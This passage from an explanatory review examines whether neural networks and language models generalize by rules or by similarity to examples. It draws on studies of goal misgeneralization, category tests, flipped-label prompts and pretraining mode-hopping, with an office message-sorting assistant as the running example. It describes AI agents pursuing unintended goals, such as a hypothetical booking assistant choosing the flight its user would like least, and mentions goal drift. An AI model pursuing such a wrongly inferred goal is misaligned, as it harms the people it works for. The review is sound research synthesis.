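The two closest examples cancel out, and the third makes waiting slightly more likely. If the urgent example appears twice in the prompt, its contribution doubles and the probability rises to 0.62, although the second copy adds no information about customers.

Suppose the learner attends only to urgency. The new message has a similarity of 1 to the urgent example and 0.050 to each routine one, so the probability is 1 / 1.10, or about 0.91. Doubling the sensitivity to 6 raises it to 0.995, almost the same as under the rule "urgent messages first". With divided attention, the same change raises the probability only from 0.45 to 0.49, so the rule-like behaviour comes from what the learner attends to, not from its sensitivity.

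Similarity can also produce the same decisions as the narrower rule. A learner with divided attention that always chose the larger sum would make every urgent customer message wait, because 0.273 is more than 0.223. Seeing how the decision changes when we change the examples or the message is therefore more informative than looking at a single decision.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares a strict rule with a similarity learner that divides its attention among several features.

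| What changes | Strict rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the examples | Errors begin where the rule and the intended goal part, near or far | Errors depend on which examples are closest; far from all of them, a default habit may take over |
| One counterexample | Can correct a wrong rule everywhere at once | Corrects the closest cases most |
| Repetition of an example | No change, or a move to a narrower rule | A stronger pull towards the repeated decision |
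| Rewording of the new case | No effect unless it changes a feature in the rule | An effect whenever it changes the resemblance |
| An exception among the examples | Stays a single case, if the learner stores it at all | Spreads to similar cases |
| A wrong inferred goal | Consistent harm in every case the rule covers | Patchy harm near the misleading examples |

Being further from the examples does not necessarily make a similarity learner less likely to put a message first. If an urgent message comes from a supplier, a kind of sender that appears in none of the examples, it is further from them overall than the customer's message. Yet the learner puts it first with a higher probability, 0.69, because the examples include no routine message from a supplier to lower that probability. A feature that no example shares, such as being written in Spanish, lowers every similarity by the same factor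 and so leaves the probability unchanged. Distance does matter if the learner also has a default habit, as a language model does from its training, because the default has more influence when the message is less similar to the examples.

A model that follows a strict rule can make errors even on inputs very similar to its examples. In an extreme case, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, "Bob" did the opposite, and the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the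 model now always answered as Alice.

Apart from the label, the new questions were about as similar to the rewarded ones as possible. A similarity learner that used both label and content would have kept much of its accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the dependence on the label, so their result shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how often it occurs on its own.

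A counterexample in the office would be an urgent customer message that went first. It rules out "urgent messages from colleagues first", and a learner that then drops the sender from its rule will handle every later urgent message correctly. The similarity learner's probability of putting an urgent message first rises from 0.45 to 0.82 for customers and from 0.69 to 0.82 for suppliers, so nearly one in five of their urgent messages will still wait.

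The early experiments are mixed on this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins everywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner. Spreading the cheese over a region around that corner helped only gradually, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Those counterexamples were close to the old spot, so heading for the corner still nearly worked. Even 2% of the levels is many counterexamples, so none of these results shows what a single one would do.

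Repetition gives a sharper test because it can shift two learners' predictions in opposite directions. Ten copies of the urgent message from a colleague raise the similarity learner's probability of putting the customer first to 0.89. Repetition lowers that probability for a learner that reasons as in Tenenbaum's number game. If colleagues and customers send equally many urgent messages, each further random example from a colleague doubles the odds that only colleagues' messages should go first. Repetition doesn't change the predictions of a learner that already has a fixed rule. Repetition also builds up unintentionally when an agent sees a record of its own actions. This is one possible cause of goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its stated goal during a long task.

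Adding tone as a third feature, with each feature getting a third of the attention, shows the effect of wording. If the urgent example is curt and both routine examples are polite, a curt urgent message from a customer goes first with probability 0.67, but a polite urgent one goes first with probability 0.21. A rule about urgency gives the same answer for both, provided that the system recognises the polite message as urgent. The rule is more vulnerable to a change in the instruction. If someone replaces "urgent" with "marked urgent", a strict rule changes its answer for every urgent message without the mark.

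Exceptions cause problems for both learners. Suppose an urgent message from a customer waited because the customer had asked for an answer the following week. For the similarity learner, the probability that the next urgent customer message goes first drops from 0.45 to 0.15. The probability for an urgent supplier message also drops, from 0.69 to 0.41, although the exception didn't involve suppliers. A learner that keeps a rule and stores the exception separately avoids these drops. But if it stores only the rule, it will put the message first the next time a customer asks for an answer the following week. People in the rectangle experiments extended a rule past an exception in one version of the task and followed the exception in another, so whether people follow the rule or the exception can depend on how the cases are presented.

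The last row of the table compares how widespread the errors are. A learner that follows the rule "urgent messages from colleagues first" makes every urgent customer message wait, however serious its content. The similarity learner in the original example makes 55% of them wait, and it errs less where the examples happen to support the right answer. Consistently pursuing a wrong goal can even be worse than having no goal. For example, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did far worse when it followed its misleading partner than an agent that moved at random.

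### Why neither way is safe

Getting a model to use rules would not make it safe, because examples that fit several goals also fit several rules. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that could fail whether it generalized by rules or by similarity. It books flights for Alice and learns her preferences from two past bookings. Alice likes low prices and dislikes night flights, but she dislikes stops most. Both times she took a non-stop night flight and turned down flights with a stop that were cheaper or during the day. The assistant looks for any set of preferences that explains these choices and settles on one in which she likes expensive night flights. It then books the flight she would like least.

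That assistant applies an explicit rule that gives each feature a fixed weight. An assistant that picked the flight most similar to her earlier ones could do just as badly, since both of those were at night and neither was the cheapest available. A third booking, in which she chose between two non-stop flights at different times of day, would help either assistant more than any change in how it generalizes.

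The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. A wrong rule fails the same way each time, so a reviewer who checks a few urgent customer messages and finds that all of them waited will soon see the pattern. One sentence may then be enough to correct it. Errors from similarity are harder to notice because some urgent messages still go first, and correcting one error may leave others in place.

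A probability of 0.45 is also useful because it means the examples barely decide the case. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep track of all the goals that fit its training and defer to a person when those goals lead to different actions. The assistant would then ask about the first urgent customer message instead of guessing. They warn that a system may become too cautious if it acts only when every candidate goal supports the same action. The method also depends on the right goal being among the candidates.

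### Predicting a goal from its history

Most early studies found that an agent had learned the wrong goal and then explained why. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use a description of an agent's training to predict what it would pursue. Their agents move through small mazes and earn a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The main analysis covered 108 agents, some trained on one goal object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing one pair in each maze and recording which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

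In training, these agents had seen only one object at a time, so they had never had to choose between two. Their choices still followed a pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

The agents extended their goals to objects with shared features, and shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. But one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects, so how much shape mattered depended on the particular shape. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

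An agent's earlier goals affected what it valued and learned later. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although they no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, which kept it from learning the new feature. For example, an agent that already valued red learned much less about crosses from a red cross than an agent with no earlier goal did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking": an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In the office, an assistant that had first learned to favour colleagues might learn little about urgency from colleagues' urgent messages.

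Brown and Young's predictive method represents each agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. In the simplest case, an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal g. The value it then gives to another object x is

V(x) = K(x, g) / ( τ · K(g, g) )

Here K(x, g) is the similarity between the object x and the goal g, summed over their features, and K(g, g) is the goal's similarity to itself. The agent pursues its goal more strongly when τ (tau) is smaller. Given the similarities that Brown and Young fitted, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red cross, and a red diamond about 29% as much.

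Like the context model, the formula lets some features count more than others, but it adds their contributions instead of multiplying them and keeps no record of individual past cases. By Hahn and Chater's definition, an agent that worked this way would not be deciding by similarity to examples, even though its goals would extend to new cases that resemble old ones. If one feature carried nearly all the weight, the agent would act much like one with a rule.

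Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 88% of the pairs that were not close to a tie, or 79% after they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the agent's last goal reached 77% rather than 88%, so earlier goals also help predict what an agent prefers. A version that ignored the order of the goals still reached 87%.

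Narrow goals such as "urgent and from a colleague" depend on a combination of features. Brown and Young took a simpler version of the method, in which training on one feature doesn't directly affect the value of another, and let it assign values to combinations as well. This raised accuracy only from 84% to 86%, so these agents apparently valued colour and shape mostly separately. They would probably pursue an object that matched only the intended colour or only the intended shape.

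The study used one type of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. It also concerns in-weights learning, so it does not show that examples in a prompt work the same way. Even among agents that learn from images, the feature with the strongest influence can differ. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour, whereas most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. To make a similar forecast for a language model, researchers would first have to measure which features of a prompt influence the model most.

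## Category tests on transformers and other learners

Brown and Young found out which features their agents valued by making them choose between objects. A related test, which Dasgupta and colleagues adapted from psychology, shows whether a learner still uses other features after it has found the one that decides a category. Researchers need only choose the training examples and see the learner's answers, so they can apply the test to anything from a linear model to a large language model.

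### One test object and three sets of examples

In the simplest version, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape doesn't affect the name. The learner must name a green circle after seeing one of three sets of examples, none of which includes a green circle.

| Condition | Examples | Rule learner's answer | Similarity learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond: dax. Purple circle: fep | Either | Either |
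| Zero-shot | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep. Purple circle: fep | Dax | Either |

In the cue conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more readily. The zero-shot condition is a check, because both kinds of learner should call the circle "dax" even though they have never seen a circle. The green diamond shares the circle's colour, while the purple diamond shares nothing with it.

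Partial exposure adds purple circles to the examples. Feps now come in both shapes, so a rule learner has direct evidence that shape doesn't matter. For a similarity learner, the green circle is equally close to the purple circle and the green diamond, which favor opposite labels. The three sorted messages in the previous section had this structure, which is why similarity gave a probability close to one half. The added examples therefore make a similarity learner less accurate, although a rule learner can fit them without changing its rule.

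Dasgupta and colleagues derive two measures from this. If A is the average accuracy on the withheld combination, then

feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = A(zero-shot) − A(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias is 0 when the learner has no preference and negative when it prefers the irrelevant feature. Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is 0 for a strict rule learner. A similarity learner that was always right in the zero-shot condition and split its answers evenly under partial exposure would score 0.5. A score above 0.5 means accuracy under partial exposure fell below chance, so the learner must have preferred the irrelevant feature.

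### Lines, film reviews and faces

To validate the measure, Dasgupta and colleagues first tested it on learners whose workings they already understood. The data were points in four clusters on a plane, and one coordinate determined the category. Both coordinates were equally easy to learn, so feature-level bias was zero.

Logistic regression, which separates the categories with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points, had a high EvR. A small neural network fell in between. Changing the settings moved the scores as expected. Giving logistic regression a third feature, the product of the two coordinates, raised its EvR, and adding a penalty that favours using few features brought it back to zero. Gaussian processes scored higher when each training point influenced only its near surroundings. Wider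 neural networks also scored higher, up to a certain width.

In the next test, a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". In the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained the word, the network classified about 84% of the test reviews correctly. Under partial exposure, where it had seen "film" only in reviews with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, its accuracy fell to 30.1%, for an EvR of 0.54.

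That score overstates how much of the failure was due to similarity. The network got only 19.7% right in the cue conflict condition, so the word was much easier for it to learn than the sentiment, and some of the drop must come from this bias. Its accuracy was still higher under partial exposure than under cue conflict, so it had learned something about sentiment.

Dasgupta and colleagues could separate the two biases better with photographs of faces, because they could compare six pairs of features that differed in how easy they were to learn. EvR depended on feature-level bias, but the trend across the pairs implied that EvR would be positive even for a pair with no feature-level bias. Network size made no clear difference. In one case, a network had to tell men from women and was tested on blond men, who never appeared in its training images. It classified about 75% of them correctly when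 its training images included no blond people at all, but only 60% when they also included correctly labelled images of blond women.

The added images might lower performance simply because they create a correlation between blond hair and women, which would hurt any learner sensitive to correlations. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with training sets that had the same correlation but different mixtures of features, and networks trained on them did much better. This control is weaker than it looks, because a quarter of the images in one category of the face experiment showed the combination being tested, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. In the version with points on a plane, that share was as low as 1%, and the gap still shrank drastically. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was nearly enough to correct the agent's goal.

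### Weights and context in small transformers

Chan and colleagues used partial exposure to compare what a transformer learns in its weights with what it learns from its prompt. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, with the first 32 forming one feature and the last 32 the other. Each feature had ten possible values, with some random variation. Nothing about these lists favors either feature in advance.

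Let A and B be two values of the first feature, and X and W two values of the second. The model is given AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and must then label BX. If it labels by the first feature alone, it gives BX the same label as BW. If it labels by similarity, the two labels are equally likely, because BX is as close to AX as to BW.

To test in-weights learning, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the prompt with irrelevant examples, so the model could succeed only by storing the labels in its weights. In all ten training runs, the model gave BX the label of BW every time.

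To test in-context learning, they first trained the model on prompts that contained three kinds of object, each shown four times with a label chosen afresh for that prompt. The final object was always one of these three kinds. The model then received prompts with AX, AW and BW and had to label BX. It chose the two labels about equally often. If it had been guessing, it would have chosen a third label in the prompts just as often.

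Chan and colleagues reason that the training for in-context learning favoured neither way of generalizing, because both solve it perfectly, but the two may not be equally easy to learn. The final object always had a close match in the prompt, so a model could succeed by finding the match and copying its label, which already involves comparing the object with examples. The researchers also trained the model on partial exposure prompts in which the correct label for BX was always that of BW. The model then applied the rule to new prompts in every run. The small transformers could therefore learn to follow rules in context, but did so only when their training required it.

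The even split also casts doubt on a simple similarity account. The prompts showed BW twice as often as AX or AW to keep the two labels equally common. In the context model, an extra copy of an example makes its label more likely. But Chan and colleagues found the same pattern of results with and without the repetition, so the transformers may have compared features without adding up the similarities of every copy.

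Chan and colleagues' result for weights is harder to reconcile with other work. The networks that classified reviews and faces also learned in their weights, but they were far from following strict rules. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Hu and colleagues withheld a region of an arithmetic table from transformers about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Those transformers relied on similar cases instead of the rules of arithmetic. These studies used different stimuli, networks and training, so "rules from weights, examples from context" describes Chan and colleagues' small transformers and may not hold for transformers in general.

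### The test on language models

Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, using words for colours and shapes. A typical prompt contained the statements that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", repeated six times in random order. The model then had to complete "a blue triangle is". If colour determines the label, the answer is "fep". In another version, shape determined the label.

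When the inputs are words rather than lists of random numbers, a model can favour one feature from the start. The researchers measured this with a control prompt that left out the red square, so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The model went by colour more often than shape. They then measured rule use as how much more often the model followed a feature when the examples showed that it decided the label. A learner that relies purely on similarity should show no increase, because the red square has nothing in common with the blue triangle.

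The 70-billion-parameter model showed an increase for both colour and shape, though it did not always follow the rule. The increase was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 1-billion-parameter model, as in the small transformers. The label the rule supported appeared in six of the statements and the other label in twelve, so a tendency to repeat the more common label would have hidden the increase rather than produced it.

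Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding layers or attention heads to the transformers trained on artificial data did not make them more rule-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language is full of rule-like patterns, and that only larger models learn these well enough to apply them to a new prompt. Their experiment training small transformers on rule-like data supports part of this explanation, by showing that training data can change how a model uses its prompt. But nobody varied the training text of the language models, so the effects of their data and size have not been separated.

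A model can also show more rule use without having formed a rule. Hahn and Chater's definition requires the model to represent a rule, but a language model could pass the test without one, by comparing the blue triangle with each example and giving more weight to colour after seeing the red square. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) makes a similar point about language learning. Its simulated learners store only examples, yet they can reproduce a pattern that looks as if they had learned abstractions first. However, its simplified setting does not map directly onto natural language.

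Chan and colleagues could not repeat the test for in-weights learning in the language models, because they would have had to control the models' training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) later compared the two kinds of learning in pretrained models by training them further. The 2022 test also involved no goals. The model only had to supply a made-up name for a coloured shape, without following a written instruction or taking any action.

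No published partial exposure test appears to cover a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude on photographs or written descriptions of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. In one of its three tasks, a cue conflict test, a model might learn that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then have to name a yellow cube.

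The models relied mostly on shape, especially with photographs, whereas Chan and colleagues' model had preferred colour. With written descriptions, they also gave more weight to whichever feature came first, so they relied more on colour when given "An object that has color red and shape cube" than when the same description put shape first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a sign of what the writer considers important. Chan and colleagues had tried four wordings and found no such difference in the overall pattern.

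In another part of the study, which comes closer to partial exposure, Allen and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 three members of a single category. When the members had different colours but the same shape, the model was somewhat more likely to extend the category to new objects of that shape. A learner that used the variation to rule out colour would do this. However, the results were noisy, and when both features varied, the model was surprisingly unlikely to extend the category at all.

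### How varied the training was

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, training determined whether a transformer used its prompt to follow a rule. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) varied only how often the same items came up in training. They tested 530 people and several small transformers on nearly the same task.

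People saw a picture in the middle of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the copy of the central picture in the ring. Nobody told them the rule, so they learned from feedback after each trial. They could succeed in training by either discovering the three-step rule or memorizing the digit that went with each picture.

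The frequency of the k-th most common picture was proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 0, every picture appeared once in 150 trials. The most common picture appeared 92 times with α = 2 and 139 times with α = 4. People then took two tests. One used new pictures, so they could solve it only by using the rule. The other used old pictures but had no copy in the ring, so they could solve it only from memory.

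| Training | People, new pictures | People, old pictures from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| One picture dominant (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Guessing gives 10%. The transformers behaved similarly, scoring near 100% on one test and near chance on the other, and both kinds of learner switched at around α = 1. The 97.4% mostly reflects memory for a single picture, so it is less impressive than it looks. People's accuracy at the end of training, about 86% on average, did not depend on α. This matters more for goals, because an observer who saw only their training results could not have told who had learned the rule.

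In some trials, the two strategies gave different answers because an old picture was three steps away from a digit other than its usual one. People who had trained on varied pictures mostly answered with the digit in the ring. The more repetitive the training, the more often people gave the digit they remembered. A model that has encountered a task many times in a single form might likewise give its usual response when the prompt requires a different one.

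The learners could also acquire both strategies. When trials with varied pictures were mixed evenly with trials that used repeated ones, about 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people did well on both tests. When the two kinds of trials came in separate blocks, people who saw the varied pictures first did better on new pictures and no worse on memory than those who saw them second. The transformers gained nothing from either order, because they lost their first strategy while learning the second. Order can affect transformers in other settings, though. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, found that networks capable of in-context learning, like people, learn better from grouped examples when a short rule governs the task, and from mixed examples when none does.

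This experiment contrasts using the prompt with using memory, which is a different contrast from rules against similarity. The transformers' weights held the three-step rule for reading an answer off the prompt, while the weights of the learners that relied on memory held individual cases. The variety of the training helps determine whether weights hold a rule or a collection of examples.

### A rule that similarity gets wrong

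Partial exposure shows what a learner prefers when the examples allow two answers. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether transformers can work out a rule when similarity to the examples points to the wrong answer. The task uses a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours together contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

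Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray gave the model no direct feedback on one of them. Suppose that pattern is 111, for which the correct output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell all give 0, the three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. Let y be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and let w(d) be the weight that a learner gives to a pattern that differs in d cells. The weighted vote of the seven known patterns is then

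S = y · [ −3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3) ]

If closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones, the bracket is never positive, so the vote never favours the correct answer. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict by similarity.

A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing output when it had to predict several steps in a row, because a wrong guess for the missing pattern caused errors in later cells, for which it did receive feedback. It succeeded in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns it had previously failed on. For two of the eight patterns, some runs learned a different rule instead. With a more complicated rule and eight missing patterns, all ten runs succeeded when feedback could pass back through the whole sequence of predictions, but none did when the model predicted only one step at a time. Its accuracy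 in the one-step runs was 63%, about what it would have got by always giving the same answer.

Gray found the same ability in a second task, in which a transformer had to identify two operations applied to a series of numbers. It had trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the four missing pairs that Gray analysed in detail, its accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while the best similarity-based method reached 18%.

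These results disprove the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but they do not show that transformers prefer rules where similarity would work as well. In the row of cells, the later steps contained enough information to determine the missing output, whereas the examples under partial exposure leave the answer open. Like Gray's transformer, an assistant that received complaints after leaving customers' urgent messages for later would have further evidence about the right answer, which an assistant with only its three sorted messages would lack.

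Gray's measurements also complicate the contrast between rules and similarity, because they show that a system can compare examples at its last step and still follow a rule overall. Methods that look for the nearest examples scored 0% when they compared the raw cells, but 72% or more when they compared the transformer's internal activity for the same cells and their neighbours. The scores were higher because the network had already computed the rule and placed patterns with the same output close together.

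Something similar may happen in tabular foundation models, networks pretrained to fill in a missing column of a table from the complete rows in their prompt. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested six of them on tasks that separate the two ways of generalizing. The models tended to rely on examples in their early layers and more on rules in deeper ones. Models with similar accuracy could also generalize quite differently. Yet *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* treats in-context learning as an average of the labels in the prompt, weighted by similarity, and builds this step explicitly into the end of the model. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier layers determine what counts as similar.

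### Putting a goal into the test

Coloured shapes with made-up names are useful because a model has no reason to expect daxes to be green, so its answer must come from the examples and its general habits. But a model already associates meanings with the words used to describe goals. It knows that "urgent" relates to what should come first, so an assistant that put the customer's urgent message on top might be acting on the word's meaning, regardless of what it learned from the examples.

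Chan and colleagues' control suggests a way around this. The first prompt would show that an urgent message from a colleague went first and a routine message from a customer waited, then ask about an urgent message from a customer. A second prompt would add a routine message from a colleague that also waited. If the model put the customer's urgent message first more often with the second prompt, it would be using the extra example as evidence that the sender doesn't matter. Knowledge of the word "urgent" could not explain the change, because the word appears in both prompts.

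Even this experiment would test only part of pursuing a goal. Naming an object takes one answer, whereas pursuing a goal takes a series of actions, often with a written instruction to follow as well. A sorting assistant could also ask the user what to do, which the category tests do not allow. The word-order results suggest that experimenters would need to choose the wording as carefully as the examples, because the same model might make different decisions about "an urgent message from a customer" and "a customer's message, marked urgent".

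## Language models that must infer the rule from examples

A pretrained language model has already learned from many film reviews, so it can label a new one "positive" without any examples. The small transformers in the previous section had no such knowledge. Researchers first tested how much a pretrained model learns from the examples in its prompt by giving it examples with the wrong labels.

### Random labels and flipped labels

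In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 12 language models 16 examples of a task, such as judging sentiment, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples.

Other changes usually lowered scores more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source. In the usual setup, where the model predicts the label from the text, scores fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the task's own labels.

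Random labels follow no pattern, so this experiment can't show whether a model would follow a consistent pattern that contradicts its training. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by flipping every label, so that enthusiastic reviews became "negative" and hostile ones "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary labels, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 usually followed the flipped examples. It gave the ordinary label 90.3% of the time after correct examples and 22.5% of the time after flipped ones.

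Training versions of Google's PaLM to follow instructions made them better at learning new labels when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual ones, but worse at following flipped labels. After flipped examples, the original PaLM gave the ordinary label as little as 31% of the time, while the instruction-trained versions never gave it less often than chance.

Small models have changed somewhat since then. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 eight flipped examples of film reviews, and the model followed them in about 52% of its answers. After ordinary examples, it labelled about 93% of reviews correctly. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, so the flipped examples contradicted an instruction as well as the model's training.

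These experiments also compare the influence of the prompt with that of the weights, so they don't show whether the model is using a rule or similarity. A model that calls a new enthusiastic review "negative" may have learned to reverse the labels, or it may be repeating the label given to the enthusiastic reviews in its prompt.

### Changes during pretraining

Early results suggested that models learn to follow flipped examples as they get larger. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many versions of OLMo3, a family of open models, saved at different points in pretraining, and found a less orderly pattern. The same model could follow the flipped labels in one version, return to the ordinary labels in a later one, and then switch again. Size still made a difference on long film reviews, where the small models always kept to the ordinary labels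 and the large ones often followed the examples.

The most striking case was an arithmetic test in which the correct answers to the examples were 1, 2, 3 and so on. A prompt might give the answers to 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, then ask for 68 − 60. Arithmetic gives 8, but continuing the sequence gives 4. After training on 2.17 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the sequence answer 81% of the time. That share was zero at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

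Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. Scores on ten common datasets stayed steady, so a developer watching only those would have missed it. One further training step made almost no difference to the model's answers, and averaging five saved versions reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers suggest that different ways of solving a problem compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one dominates. In a small follow-up experiment, they continued training one version on data chosen to favour either arithmetic or continuing the sequence. Each choice made the model favour the intended approach more consistently.

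Continuing the sequence means following an abstract rule, "add one to the previous answer," which fits every example as well as "do the arithmetic" does. Wen and colleagues treat it as shallow pattern-matching, but at 2.19 trillion tokens the model might have been following a rule other than the intended one. If so, it had the same problem as the office assistant that puts only colleagues' urgent messages first.

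The experiments used models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they don't show that a finished chat model hops in this way. But some differences between saved versions persisted after further training. After the researchers trained two versions on the same mathematics data, the one that had done well on their tests scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the one that had done badly scored 29.8%. Results were also not always consistent between tests. Across saved versions, the tendency to follow flipped labels on short film reviews correlated at only 0.43 with the same tendency on long ones.

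### Stating a rule and applying it

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether a model could state the rule behind a set of examples and whether it could apply the rule to a new case. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. The rule might add some of the numbers, copy or swap them, replace them with a constant, or multiply them and add a constant. For example, a rule that replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third would turn 3, 3, 7 into 10, 10, 7.

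A model usually saw five such pairs. In one task it had to state the rule, and in the other it had to apply the rule to a new list, for example changing 3, 4, 7 to 11, 11, 7. The researchers also presented the same rules as Python functions and as everyday word problems, such as ones about trading goods, and made similar puzzles with letters.

With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated 41% of the rules correctly but transformed 68% of the new lists correctly. The figures for Claude 3.5 were 44% and 79%. Most other combinations of model and format showed a gap in the same direction, but a few did not. With lists of eight numbers, for example, GPT-4 stated 46% of the rules correctly and transformed 42% of the lists correctly.

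Lucky guesses probably do not explain why models are better at transforming lists than at stating rules, even though a list may be easier to guess than a rule. When Li and colleagues changed one example in each prompt so that it broke the rule, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% at stating rules and from 66% to 15% at transforming lists. Lucky guesses would not have depended so heavily on the examples.

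A model could also be using a rule that it cannot put into words, as some psychologists believe people do. When the prompt told GPT-4o to write a rule first and then apply it, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56%. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o silently uses the rule it would write down, because writing down a rule it was already using should have made little difference. In another test, as the number of examples increased, models could usually transform a new list before they could state the rule. Both results are still compatible with a rule that the model represents internally but describes badly.

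The models in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and Li and colleagues did not test OpenAI's then-new reasoning model, o1. They did try having GPT-4o propose five rules, check them against the examples and revise them up to three times. With this method, GPT-4o stated 66% of the rules correctly, much more than without checking, and transformed 79% of the new lists correctly, only slightly more than when it answered directly.

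### How near the useful examples are

If the models were not relying on rules they could state, they might have been relying on similar examples. Li and colleagues measured the distance between an example's input list x and the new list t by the largest difference at any position:

d(x, t) = maxₖ |xₖ − tₖ|

Here k is the position in the list. The distance between 3, 3, 7 and 3, 4, 7 is 1, because only the middle number differs, by 1. In the main comparison, an example counted as near if its distance was at most 1. It was partly near if some but not all of its numbers were within 1 of the number in the same position. Otherwise it was far.

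The researchers then filled prompts with examples of only one kind. GPT-4o's accuracy on lists of five numbers was as follows.

| Number of examples | Random | All near | All partly near | All far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 78% | 48% | 46% |
| 5 | 66% | 84% | 69% | 49% |
| 8 | 76% | 86% | 75% | 61% |

Random prompts gave about the same accuracy as partly near ones, as expected, since they contain mostly the same kind of example. Two random digits are within 1 of each other 28% of the time, so about 80% of random lists have at least one number near its counterpart, but only about one in 600 is near at all five positions. Most random prompts therefore had no fully near example to remove. Removing the partly near examples as well lowered accuracy from 66% to 49% with five examples, and from 36% to 23% in the word problems.

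A model that had worked out the rule would not need an example close to the new list. But near examples could also help a model find the rule, because it is easier to see what a rule does when little else changes. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took puzzles in which GPT-4o had transformed the new list correctly and tested it on other lists, with the same examples in the prompt. If near examples had revealed the rule, the model should have done well on all of these lists.

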